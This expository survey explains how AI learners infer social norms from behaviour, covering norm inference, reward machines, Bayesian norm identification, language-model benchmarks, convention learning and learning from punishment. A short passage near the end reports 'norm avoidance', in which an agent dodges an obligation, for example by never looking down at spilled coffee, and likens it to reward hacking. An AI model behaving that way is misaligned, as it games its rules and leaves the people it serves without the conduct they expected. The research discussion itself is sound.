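In their other experiment, Kasenberg and colleagues applied norm inference to demonstrators that followed no norms. They made 50 grids of 16 squares and gave every square a random reward. A demonstrator that knew the rewards produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps in each grid, although 20 per cent of its moves went in the wrong direction. The learner inferred rules from these trajectories and then tried to follow the rules.

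In many of the grids, the learner earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. This is less surprising given that the best plan in such a grid is often to go to a good square and stay there, which the rule "always be in this square" describes well. The researchers did not report how an IRL learner did in the same grids.

They compare norm inference to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The prediction can be useful even if the thing has neither. Similarly, they argue, a learner can usefully assume that an agent is following a rule even if it is not. They present this as a kind of wager, because IRL may fail badly if the observed agents follow norms that depend on history, while norm inference can still do reasonably well if the agents are only pursuing rewards.

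The wager makes sense for a learner that wants to reproduce the demonstrator's success, but less sense for the newcomer with a parcel. If the customers merely like the garden, norm inference could lead the newcomer to treat their preference as a rule and take the long way out unnecessarily.

### Can memory simply be added?

IRL could learn the right behaviour in the consent test and the hallway example if the designer added the missing fact to the description of the situation. Kasenberg and colleagues agree, but doubt that this works in general. They argue that a designer practically has to know the norm already to know which part of the past to include, and then there is no need to learn it. Including the entire past would not work either, because the learner would never be in the same situation twice and could not generalise from what it had seen.

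A learner could also work out for itself what to remember. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that norm inference does this, because each candidate formula comes with an automaton that stores the relevant history. They accept that other methods could do the same, such as a neural network with internal memory, although people would find its memory harder to interpret.

In norm inference, the designer still has to supply the list of propositions. The learner can discover that it matters which door an agent used only if "came in by the near door" is on that list. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that IRL also tends to rely on a list of features. The designer has to anticipate which events might matter, but does not have to know how a rule will combine them.

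Reward machines keep the reward function and add memory to it. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as an automaton that changes state when certain events happen and selects which reward function applies at each step. In the paper's example, an agent has to take coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward, even for reaching the office. When the agent picks up the coffee, the machine moves to a state in which reaching the office earns 1 point. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

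A reward machine for the café would move to one state when a customer came in by the near door and to another when they came in by the far door. In each state, it would penalize leaving by the other door. As with the automata for LTL, adding the machine's state to the description lets ordinary learning methods work again.

The machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot keep an unlimited count. It could enforce a limit of two free refills, which requires distinguishing only a few cases, but not a rule that allows customers as many refills as drinks they have ever bought.

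Researchers can also infer reward machines from behaviour. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, do so from states and policies, without observing rewards or being given a list of the events that matter. They work out what data are sufficient, and in one version the learner can query how particular trajectories would continue. Their examples are small grids, but they show that a form of IRL can learn history-dependent behaviour without a designer who knows what the learner must remember.

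Memory therefore no longer separates IRL from norm inference, but the two still differ in how the learner uses the result. A reward machine expresses a rule as a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh, while a formula defines what counts as a violation, and how much violations matter is set in the planner.

### Obligatory until someone does otherwise

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) replaces the slow search for formulas with a simple procedure. When the learner sees an agent take an action in a situation, it assumes the action is obligatory there. If it later sees a different action in the same situation, it treats both as permitted. It treats every action it has not seen as forbidden, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary. It then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted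 actions.

In the café, a robot that had watched the first 19 customers would infer that it must head for the far door. After watching the twentieth, it would infer that both directions are permitted. The method assumes that all the observed agents obey the norms, so a single violation can lead it to classify a prohibited action as permitted.

Scheutz and Little tested the procedure in a simulated supermarket, where the task was to reach the shopping baskets from anywhere in the shop. They divided the shop into 437 squares, of which 88 were inaccessible or next to the baskets. They trained an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 50 points for each norm violation, and recorded 1,000 demonstrations from it. From these, the learner found a single obligatory action in 278 of the other 349 squares, or about 80 per cent.

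With so few choices left, the learner reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training. An agent without the demonstrations needed about 1,500 practice runs to do well. In the full shopping task, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations, such as bumping into shelves or other shoppers, in a single run early in training. The constrained learner committed none, because it could take only actions that a norm-abiding agent had taken in the same place.

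The comparison of learning speeds leaves out the training needed to produce the demonstrations. They came from an agent that had trained for 2,500 runs and received a penalty whenever it broke a norm. In the 278 squares with a single obligatory action, the new learner copies that agent, so much of its advantage may come from imitation rather than from learned norms. The natural comparison would be with a behavioural clone trained on the same 1,000 demonstrations, which Scheutz and Little leave to future work.

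They also ran maximum entropy IRL, which took about 50 hours on this simple task. It recovered a reward much like the demonstrator's, with a large bonus for reaching the baskets and a small penalty for each step, but they considered none of this useful for learning norms. They conclude that IRL is impractical for anything much more complex. But Ziebart and colleagues had used the same method on a city's road network, which is far larger, so the 50 hours may be due more to the particular program than to the method.

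### Mistaking the best action for a duty

In most of the supermarket, the action the learner labelled obligatory was only a step on a good route to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the learner may mistake the best action for an obligation, and an action nobody had a reason to choose for a prohibition. Treating these as norms is cautious and keeps the learner from breaking norms, but the learned "norms" describe the shop's rules poorly.

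They also tried to infer more general duties. From two complete shopping trips with different shopping lists, the learner identified the locations that both shoppers visited and noted what changed between one shared location and the next. It concluded that a shopper must get a basket, put food in it, pay, and go to the exit. The simulation has 12 programs that detect norm violations, such as shoplifting and standing too close to other shoppers, but none requires anyone to take a basket or buy food. The learner found the duty to pay, but it also treated ordinary parts of shopping as duties. A demonstration in which a shopper came in, looked around and left would have helped it distinguish the two.

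The simpler obligations also apply only to the task in which the learner observed them. An obligation to turn left to reach the baskets is no use to a robot delivering a parcel, or to one in a supermarket with a different layout. More general duties, such as paying, could carry over to other tasks and shops, which is one reason Scheutz and Little want to infer them.

The method also assumes that actions always have their intended effect. If a robot slips on a wet floor and ends up where no demonstrator has been, it will treat every action there as forbidden and have no guidance on how to get back. Behavioural clones have a similar difficulty in unfamiliar situations. Scheutz and Little suggest that the robot could try actions until it reaches a familiar place, or use its more general duties or background knowledge to work out how to get back.

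### When rules conflict

Customers sometimes have to choose which rule to break. Suppose a café forbids using the near door and also forbids pushing past people, and a crowd is blocking the far door. A customer who leaves by the near door shows that they consider the rule about the door less important. Kasenberg and Scheutz infer the relative importance of rules from such choices, and call this inverse norm conflict resolution.

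Each rule φ_i has a weight w_i, and the total cost of a trajectory is

Σ_i w_i Viol_{φ_i}(τ).

An agent that cannot satisfy every rule chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost. The learner already knows the rules and looks for the rule weights that make this policy most like the observed behaviour. As in IRL, it assumes that the agent is less likely to make a choice with a higher cost.

They tested the method on a grid of nine squares. The demonstrator started in the bottom-left corner and had two rules, to be in the top-left square and to avoid the square in between. As the second rule becomes more important, the best route takes a wider detour, until the demonstrator gives up on the top-left square. They also included two irrelevant rules, which were the opposites of the real ones.

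| Demonstrator's behaviour | True weights (reach, avoid) | Inferred weights (reach, avoid) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad square | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 |
| Goes round through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 |
| Goes round by the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 |
| Gives up on the good square | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 |

In the first three cases, the inferred weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the fourth, the learner also gave up on the good square, but it chose some wrong actions and assigned a little weight to one of the irrelevant rules.

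The inferred weights are often inaccurate because a range of weights produces the same route. In the first case, the demonstrator goes straight through the bad square as long as the second weight is less than about 1.8 times the first, so the learner cannot tell from this behaviour where in that range the true ratio lies. In a new place, two sets of weights that produced the same route on the old grid might lead to different choices. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that more varied demonstrations would narrow the range. They also suggest that a learner could invent new dilemmas and ask someone what they would do.

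The computing time grows exponentially with the number of rules, which the researchers say makes the method impractical for real robots. They also wrote the goal "Be in the top-left square" as a rule. This puts the goal on the same scale as a prohibition, so it can outweigh the prohibition, as it does in the first row of the table.

### Giving reasons

Arnold and colleagues argue that an agent living among people must be able to account for its actions. A robot in a queue that is asked what it is doing could answer with a goal (it is waiting for a ticket) or a norm (this is how queues work). People may also want to know what the robot would have done in different circumstances. A robot that plans from explicit rules can give the rule that led to its action. Scheutz and Little give the example of a shopping robot that explains, "I had to pay before leaving the store."

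Explicit rules are also easier to correct. Arnold and colleagues describe a shopper who wants a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to them. Getting caught stealing it carries a penalty equivalent to $100. Buying it brings a gain of 30 and stealing it brings 60 − 100p on average, where p is the chance of getting caught, so stealing is the better choice whenever p is below 0.3. A learner that uses IRL to imitate such shoppers will learn to steal. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that learning by observation in general carries this danger, not just IRL. They argue that someone who discovers the problem can tell a rule-based agent "do not steal", whereas it is much harder to correct a reward function in conversation.

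When a robot plans with an explicit rule, the rule accurately explains its decision, but may still be wrong about the people the robot learned from. After watching the two shopping trips, Scheutz and Little's robot could explain that it took a basket because shoppers are obliged to. This would be a true account of its planning even if shoppers had no such obligation, and a shop assistant who heard it could then correct the robot.

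### The spirit of a norm

A correct but incomplete rule can also lead to bad behaviour. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, discuss cases in which someone follows the letter of a norm but misses its purpose. A driver should stop at a red light, but not wait forever at one that is broken. A shopper with 12 huge cases of bottles complies with a "12 items or less" sign while holding up everybody behind them. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot stopped on the sloping part of the kerb at a crossing and blocked a person in a wheelchair who needed to get off the road.

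Arnold and Scheutz argue that behaviour alone is not enough to learn norms. Duties are hard to tell from best actions, and an action that people take may be a violation that nobody punished. In their example, a robot that had learned by IRL and had seen pushing only in other contexts would have no reason to push a distracted pedestrian out of the way of a truck. The same objection applies to Scheutz and Little's later method, which would treat the push as forbidden because no demonstrator had pushed anyone in that situation.

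They propose that a learner should first identify its social context, such as someone asking for directions. It should then learn which norms apply there and which to follow when they conflict. Only then should it look for the best way to reach its own goal within those norms. The newcomer in the café needs to do something similar. Arnold and Scheutz consider only the final step solved. Someone can ask for directions in a station, on a pavement or over the phone, so the physical features of a context are a poor guide to which norms apply.

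Reactions are harder to interpret in these cases too. People may reprimand or fine someone who breaks a rule, but they are more likely to roll their eyes at someone who follows it too literally.

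## Learning shared norms from a group whose members want different things

Most of the learners described so far treat the 20 customers as one demonstrator with one goal, but the customers are on different errands. If nearly all of them pass up a door that would save 4 steps, each is unlikely to have a separate reason. A single rule that they all know would explain the pattern.

A learner can infer a group's norms by assuming that its members have their own goals but share the same norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this assumption shared normativity. When an agent acts against its apparent self-interest, the learner counts that as evidence of a norm and combines such evidence across the group.

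### Early work on identifying norms

Researchers who study groups of software agents worked on the newcomer's problem much earlier. Savarimuthu (2011), in *Norm Learning in Multi-agent Societies*, reviews four approaches: copying the majority, learning by trial and error, asking for advice, and searching records of other agents' interactions for patterns. Savarimuthu doubts that copying alone leads to norms, because an agent that copies the majority has no notion that others expect the behaviour. An agent that learns by trial and error also lacks this notion, since it adopts whichever strategy brings the most reward and treats that as the norm.

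Savarimuthu's approach starts from visible sanctions and searches for patterns. In a simulated park, for example, the learner infers from punishments that the group forbids littering. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* uses association rule mining, which finds events that tend to occur together, to pick out candidate prohibitions. However, norms are hard to identify this way if nobody visibly punishes or rewards anyone.

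Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, learn from compliance as well. For each candidate norm, they track the odds that it is in force, compared with there being no norms at all. After each observation they compute

new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norms).

They assume that an agent chooses at random among the routes to its goal, after discarding those that break the norm if it has decided to comply. Suppose café customers decide to comply 95 per cent of the time. They then use the far door with probability 0.975 if there is a rule and 0.5 if there is none, so each far-door exit roughly doubles the odds of a rule, and each near-door exit divides them by 20. The 19 far-door exits and one near-door exit observed multiply the odds by about 16,000, so the evidence still strongly favours a rule despite the violation.

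The researchers tested the method on a random network of 35 places. In one comparison, the observed agents had a 30 per cent chance of ignoring the norms. After 20 observations, 67 per cent of the plans the learner made under its inferred norms complied with the real norms, compared with 5 per cent for a method that relied on sanctions and zero for one that assumed near-total compliance. Both of those methods inferred norms that ruled out almost every acceptable plan. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers wrote the test norms in its rule language.

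Different norms can also produce the same behaviour. In a café with two doors, people who follow the norm will use the far door whether it bans the near door or requires the far one. A learner could tell these two norms apart only if the café opened a third door.

The calculation so far ignores how far away each door is. Cranefield and colleagues also gave every route the same weight, but they suggested that a learner would identify norms sooner if it took the cost of each route into account. In the café, a customer who dislikes walking would rarely choose the far door without a rule, so each far-door exit would multiply the odds by about 53 instead of 2.

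### Each agent's reward, minus the cost of breaking norms

Such research was still rare three years later, when *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) could cite only a few simulation studies of how agents infer norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then combined shared norms with agents that plan in their own interest. Their model, a norm-augmented Markov game, extends a Markov decision process to several agents and adds each agent's beliefs about the group's norms.

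In the simulation, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats and loses 0.01 points for each action. Apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so it goes against an agent's immediate interest. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian".

The norms are explicit rules. A prohibition specifies some actions and the outcome that makes them violations. An obligation has a trigger, a required outcome and a deadline. For example, one obligation is that when more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

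An agent subtracts the expected cost of breaking norms from its own reward:

R′_i = R_i − Σ_ν P(ν) C_i(ν) ν(h).

As before, ν(h) is 1 if history h violates norm ν and 0 otherwise. P(ν) is the agent's belief that the norm exists, and C_i(ν) is how much agent i minds breaking it. Only R_i represents what the agent wants for itself, so the learner keeps its own goal rather than adopting anyone else's.

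Planning with this formula is difficult because obligations require agents to plan far ahead and there are many possible sets of norms. The agents therefore use two simpler planning modes, both of which take account of prohibitions. Normally, they plan to collect apples. Once something triggers an obligation, they ignore apples and plan only to fulfil it. If several obligations are active, they deal with them in the order they arose.

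The agents also simplify how they handle uncertainty. An agent can treat a norm as real once its probability reaches a threshold, set at 0.95 in the experiments. Or it can draw a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follow them for a while, and then draw again. This lets it try norms it is unsure of.

To learn the norms, an agent updates its belief in each one after every action it sees:

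P_new(ν) ∝ π(a | h, s, ν) P_old(ν), where π(a | h, s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a)).

Q^ν(s, a) is the value of action a to an agent that knows norm ν and plans accordingly. Apart from the norm, this is the noisily rational model from inverse reinforcement learning. The learner assumes that the other agents already know the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to infer what each of them believes. It also updates its belief in each norm separately, as if no other norm existed, because there are too many combinations of norms to check.

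### How two customers can settle the matter

Suppose the newcomer starts with a probability of 0.1 that the café has a rule against using the near door. Customers use the far door 95 per cent of the time if the rule exists. Without it, customers who care only about distance use the far door 1.8 per cent of the time. After one far-door exit, the probability of the rule is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.018) ≈ 0.85.

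After a second customer, the probability of a rule is 0.997. If a third customer then uses the near door, it falls only to 0.94. After all 20 exits in the record, the odds in favour of a rule are about 10³⁰ to 1.

After the first exit, the robot's choice of door depends on how it handles uncertainty. With a threshold of 0.95, it still uses the near door. If it draws norms at random, it follows the rule 85 per cent of the time. If it compares expected steps, counting a violation as 20 steps, the near door now comes to 20 and the far door to 7, so it uses the far door.

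### A liking that everyone shares

As with the strict ban, these odds come from comparing the rule with only one alternative, that customers care only about distance. If every customer instead likes the garden enough to walk 6.9 extra steps for it, as inverse reinforcement learning inferred, they will use the far door 95 per cent of the time without any rule.

Every exit is equally probable under this shared liking and under the rule, so watching more exits cannot help the robot tell them apart. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 for the rule and 0.01 for the shared liking, it will end at about 0.91 for the rule and 0.09 for the liking, whether it watches 20 customers or 20,000. Its observations have ruled out indifference to the doors, but the ten-to-one ratio comes entirely from its starting probabilities.

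Watching many people does help if their tastes are independent. Suppose each customer independently has a 5 per cent chance of liking the garden this much. Without a rule, customers would use the far door about 6.5 per cent of the time on average. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that there is a rule, 20 exits by different customers would raise the odds of a rule to about 10²⁰ to 1. If one regular customer made all 20 exits, a single unusual taste would explain them, and the robot's belief in a rule would never rise much above 0.69.

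But people's preferences are often correlated, and most people like a pleasant garden. The robot therefore needs to see customers in a situation where those who like the garden would act differently from those following a rule. On a rainy day the garden has little appeal, so customers who merely like it should switch to the near door.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, build the ambiguity into their definition of a norm. Each agent's reward is

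R_i(s) = R_individual,i(s) + R_norm(s),

where everyone has the same R_norm and expects the others to follow it. The learner infers R_norm by applying inverse reinforcement learning to the whole group. In this model, a norm of driving on the right is a collective preference for being on the right. Such a learner can predict the traffic, but R_norm contains no record of whether driving on the left would be a violation or merely unpopular. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's rules do contain this distinction, although the behaviour that led the learner to a rule may have come from a shared liking.

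### What the learner got right and wrong

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's main experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents for 300 steps. The researchers listed 68 candidate norms and gave each a starting probability of 0.05. They ran each condition 13 times and counted a norm as learned once its probability reached 0.95.

When the experienced agents followed five norms, the learner found 83 per cent of them on average (its recall), but only 32 per cent of the norms it learned were real (its precision). It therefore learned roughly 13 norms, of which about 4 were real. Earlier methods that learned habits from rewards and punishments needed millions of steps, but this learner needs the list of candidate norms and much more computation per step. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* avoids listing every candidate by sampling from a grammar of possible norms.

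More observation made the learner less precise. After 75 steps, its precision was 0.47 and its recall was 0.25. Over the remaining steps it found most of the real norms, but it picked up false ones faster. When only one norm was active, its final precision was 0.06.

Some of the false norms prohibited things that had never happened. Agents regularly cleaned the river, so it seldom became very dirty, and the learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. Where the river was neglected, an agent that obeyed this rule would stand still when someone needed to go and clean it. Similarly, if a café's staff have never let the clean cups run out, a robot there could conclude that it must not move when there are none.

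Other false norms overlapped with real ones. A cleaner who always acts when the river is 30 per cent dirty also appears to follow a rule to clean at 40 per cent. The learner updates its belief in each rule separately, so the same behaviour raises its belief in both. Considering the rules together could show that the 30 per cent rule already explains the cleaning. The extra rules lower the measured precision but may make little difference to how the learner behaves.

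The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but the learner's average belief in this obligation was only about 0.4 after 300 steps. Farmers often failed to pay because they had to run after the cleaners, and the learner took these failures as evidence against the obligation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a better learner would distinguish a rule people are trying and failing to keep from a rule that doesn't exist. In a crowded café, for example, customers who know they should return their cups may leave them on the tables because they can't get to the counter.

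With all five norms in force, the agents collected more apples in total, and far fewer fields stopped producing. Most of this benefit seems to have come from the cleaning obligations. The prohibitions on picking apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because agents that obeyed them had fewer apples to eat.

*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) makes the same assumption in a later model of healthcare. Its agents combine observations from many agents and infer norms from behaviour that does not seem to benefit the agent doing it. They also adjust their belief in a norm according to how effective it seems. That adjustment could mislead a newcomer, because a group may enforce a rule that achieves nothing.

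### Passing norms on, and inventing them

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms persist after the agents who know them die. Six agents formed three pairs, one for each role. The original norms came from three agents who were experienced at the start. When an agent died, it was replaced by a "child" that looked the same but knew none of the norms.

A prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive even with lifespans of 600 steps, and the group eventually forgot all of them. An agent could see all five others obeying the prohibition, but a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents also drew a new set of norms at random every 10 steps. If an agent on its way to clean the river drew a set without the cleaning obligation, it went back to collecting apples, and its child saw one fewer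 example of cleaning.

In another experiment, three agents started with no established norms and came to agree on some. Many were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute this to the cost each agent attaches to breaking a norm it believes in, which can keep a norm in place even when it helps nobody.

The learning rule also helps to explain this, because each agent assumes that the others know the norms for certain and so treats another agent's experiment as evidence from an expert. If two delivery robots learn only from each other, one may use the far door to test a possible rule. The other then becomes more confident that the rule exists and uses the far door too, which seems to confirm the first robot's guess. This matters less in a café full of people who know the rules, because most of the evidence comes from them.

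### A learner built to comply

The experiments test whether an agent can find out what the norms are, but not whether it will choose to follow them. Violation costs gave the agents a motive to comply. The researchers argue that motivation is a smaller problem for machines than for people, since "we can often design them to want to comply with norms."

In their simulation, an agent earns 1 point for an apple and loses 1 point for breaking a prohibition, so it gains nothing by taking a forbidden apple. A more valuable prize could outweigh the penalty.

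An agent that counts violations may also look for ways to stop a rule from applying. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well. For example, a robot that must clean up any coffee it sees on the floor could avoid the duty by never looking down. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents ignore an obligation until something triggers it, so they wouldn't plan to avoid one this way, but they also don't prepare for obligations they could foresee.

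### Language models as newcomers

*NormGym*, the recent benchmark in which a newcomer joins a simulated community, tests the same ability without giving the newcomer a list of candidate norms. Li and colleagues used 50 arbitrary norms and communities of 6 to 10 agents that each had their own goal. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm before the test.

The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without breaking the norm in 55.3 per cent of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 per cent of episodes, but in 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it.

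The models learned most from breaking the norm themselves, less from seeing others break it, and almost nothing from others' compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed for 56 steps that agents must keep a minimum distance from members of other groups, even though it saw 173 moves that would have broken such a rule go unpunished. It revised this belief only after being penalized for one of its own moves. Most human participants, by contrast, reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

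Compliance is informative only if the observer has some idea of what the other agents would have done without the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner works this out for each candidate norm by planning as the other agents would. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its success rate on new norms rose from zero to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

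The models did better at ignoring a shared habit. In a test on eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, all the other agents also performed an irrelevant behaviour. The model never mistook this behaviour for the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms. However, nobody punished agents for leaving out the behaviour, which gave the model a clue missing from the record of café exits.

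### Learning a convention without stating it as a rule

An agent can also fit in with a group without representing any rule. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) studies conventions such as which side of the road to drive on. In game theory, a convention is one of several possible equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. If everyone else drives on the left, a driver does best by driving on the left too, and the same is true of the right.

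An agent can learn to drive by self-play, practising in a simulator with other learners. They will settle on one side and avoid crashing into each other, but it may be the wrong side for the society the agent later joins. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore add a small number of observations from that society. Each simulated agent i maximises

expected reward + λ Σ log π_i(a | s),

where the sum runs over the observed situations and actions of the agent in its position, and λ sets their weight. The second term is behavioural cloning. Every learner in the simulator trains on such observations, so the whole simulated group moves towards the real group's convention.

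In the traffic game, 10 agents earned 1 point for each destination they reached and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced some groups that drove on the left and others that drove on the right. With just 20 observations, 2 for each agent, the new method usually learned a compatible convention. Cloning could not learn to drive well from so little data. The observations only have to show which convention the group uses, because the agent can learn everything else through practice.

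Language is another convention. In a second game, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Cloning was enough to learn the speaker's part, which only requires matching three landmarks to three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, who also has to learn how to move, while the combined method worked for both parts.

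The observations can lead learners to a convention that they would almost never find by themselves. In a hunting game, an agent earned 1 point for gathering a plant, while two agents that caught a stag together earned 5 each. An agent that hunted the stag alone got nothing. Early in training, partners rarely turned up at the right moment, so agents trained by ordinary self-play always ended up gathering plants. Agents given a moderate number of observations of successful hunters often learned to hunt together.

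Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for simpler learners that take turns choosing the best response to each other. If moving closer to a convention always gives the other player more reason to follow it, starting from observed actions can make the group's convention easier to reach and never makes it harder. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), which builds on this work, describes the data as enlarging the set of starting points from which self-play reaches the right convention.

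Metcalf, Theobald and Apostoloff (2018), in *Learning Sharing Behaviors with Arbitrary Numbers of Agents*, take a similar approach to turn-taking. Several agents build a tower that collapses if two of them place a block at the same time. The learner predicts what the others will do next and uses rewards to learn when to take its turn, without forming a rule about whose turn it is.

People may represent such conventions more explicitly. Ho and colleagues had pairs of people pass each other in a grid three rows wide, where they had to be in different rows as they passed. If one player keeps to the top row, the middle and bottom rows are equally good for the other, so a player who only responds to the partner's habits has no reason to stick to one of them. A model of such players often changed rows between rounds. The human players did so in only 14 per cent of rounds, much like Ho and colleagues'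 model of players who infer a shared norm, though the people collided more often than that model predicted.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's method keeps the learner's own reward and needs few observations, which would suit the newcomer in the café. But it assumes that the group is already at an equilibrium, where nobody has a reason to deviate. Driving on the wrong side of the road, for example, hurts the driver who does it. A café customer who breaks the rule, by contrast, saves 4 steps no matter how many others keep it. A robot practising in a simulated café with only walking distance in its reward would therefore learn to use the near door, and its observations would conflict with what it had learned from practice. Using the far door becomes an equilibrium only if something outweighs the 4 steps saved by breaking the rule, such as other people's objections.

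## Learning from disapproval and punishment

A self-interested customer may walk to the far door to avoid other people's disapproval. That disapproval also gives an observer evidence of which behaviour the group rejects.

Suppose the newcomer considers two explanations equally likely: a rule against using the near door, and a liking for the garden that all the customers share. Counting exits cannot separate them, but what happens to the twentieth customer can. Suppose that if there is a rule, somebody rebukes half the people who use the near door. If there is no rule, somebody rebukes 1 per cent of them anyway, perhaps for letting in a draught. After one rebuke, the probability of a rule is

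(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.98.

If nobody objects, it falls to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.34.

Silence is weaker evidence than a rebuke because half of all violations go unpunished even if the rule exists. If breaking a rule is as bad as walking 20 steps, the near door is worth using only when the probability of a rule is below 0.2, which takes three near-door exits without a rebuke. A rebuke is stronger evidence when people rarely complain for other reasons. If they rebuke 10 per cent of near-door users when there is no rule, one rebuke raises the probability of a rule only to 0.83.

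The newcomer also has to wait for somebody to break the rule. If 1 customer in 20 uses the near door and half of those are rebuked, a newcomer that watches 20 customers has only a 40 per cent chance of seeing a rebuke. It could use the near door itself and see what happens, but that may be the violation it wants to avoid.

A rebuke can deter an agent as well as inform it. A rebuke that comes half the time deters a self-interested customer only if it is at least as unpleasant as walking 8 extra steps. A robot can learn from a rebuke even if it loses nothing from it. If it dislikes rebukes but cannot tell what provoked them, it has a reason to change its behavior but does not know what to change. *Punish and Voice* separates the two effects in people playing a public-goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot. Some groups could punish, some could send messages, and some could do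 both. Punishment raised cooperation when players combined it with a message about the norm.

### Predicting what a group will punish

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built a learner that relies on a public record of punishments. It needs neither a list of candidate norms nor a model of what other agents want.

Their agents can hit a nearby agent with a beam, or "zap" it. Whenever one agent has another in range, the whole group receives a record of what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Each agent trains its own classifier Ψ on these records by minimising

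L = −average of [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))],

where c is what the agent with the beam saw, z is 1 if it fired and 0 if it did not, and Ψ(c) is the predicted probability that it fires. This is essentially behavioural cloning applied to the group's reactions instead of its conduct.

An agent gains a bonus α for punishing another agent with a zap when the classifier's output, Ψ, is at least 0.5, and loses β for zapping when Ψ is lower. It adds this to its ordinary reward and learns by trial and error. Agents get no bonus for complying, so any that comply do so because others zap them when they don't.

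In one test game, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster when that colour makes up a larger share of the berry patches, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries and half get twice as much from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Each agent's body takes the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who has been planting which colour. In the second game, apples grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

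Groups with the classifier settled on one colour or one kind of pollution more often than groups of otherwise similar learners without it. They also collected more total reward, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. They zapped about as often in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from zapping on different occasions.

The method amplifies whatever pattern of punishment happens to arise early. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that there may be games in which their agents would only arrive at harmful or unfair norms. A newcomer that learned from such a group would correctly learn what the group punishes, but not whether the norm benefits anyone.

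The classifier also treats every zap as disapproval, although agents zap each other to get food as well. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the first pattern it learned was something like zapping a rival to get a visible berry. Similarly, a customer who snaps at somebody standing in the near doorway may be enforcing a rule or just trying to get past.

A successful norm can also be hard to keep learning, because once nobody shirks, nobody punishes shirking. A classifier that keeps training may then forget that the group objects to it. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the cleaning game, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell back. They could not establish why. The classifier may have forgotten the norm, or the remaining random zaps may have trained it to mark cooperating agents for punishment.

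In another version, each agent learned only from the zaps it saw. These groups did better than groups without a classifier but worse than those with the public record. A newcomer to a café can likewise learn only from the disapproval they see, unless customers tell them about other incidents.

### Rules that serve no visible purpose

Members of a well-behaved group also have little evidence of whether the others would still punish a violation. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that arbitrary rules help make up for this lack. They call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it does not, as with a dress code. People can still care a great deal about the silly rules they follow.

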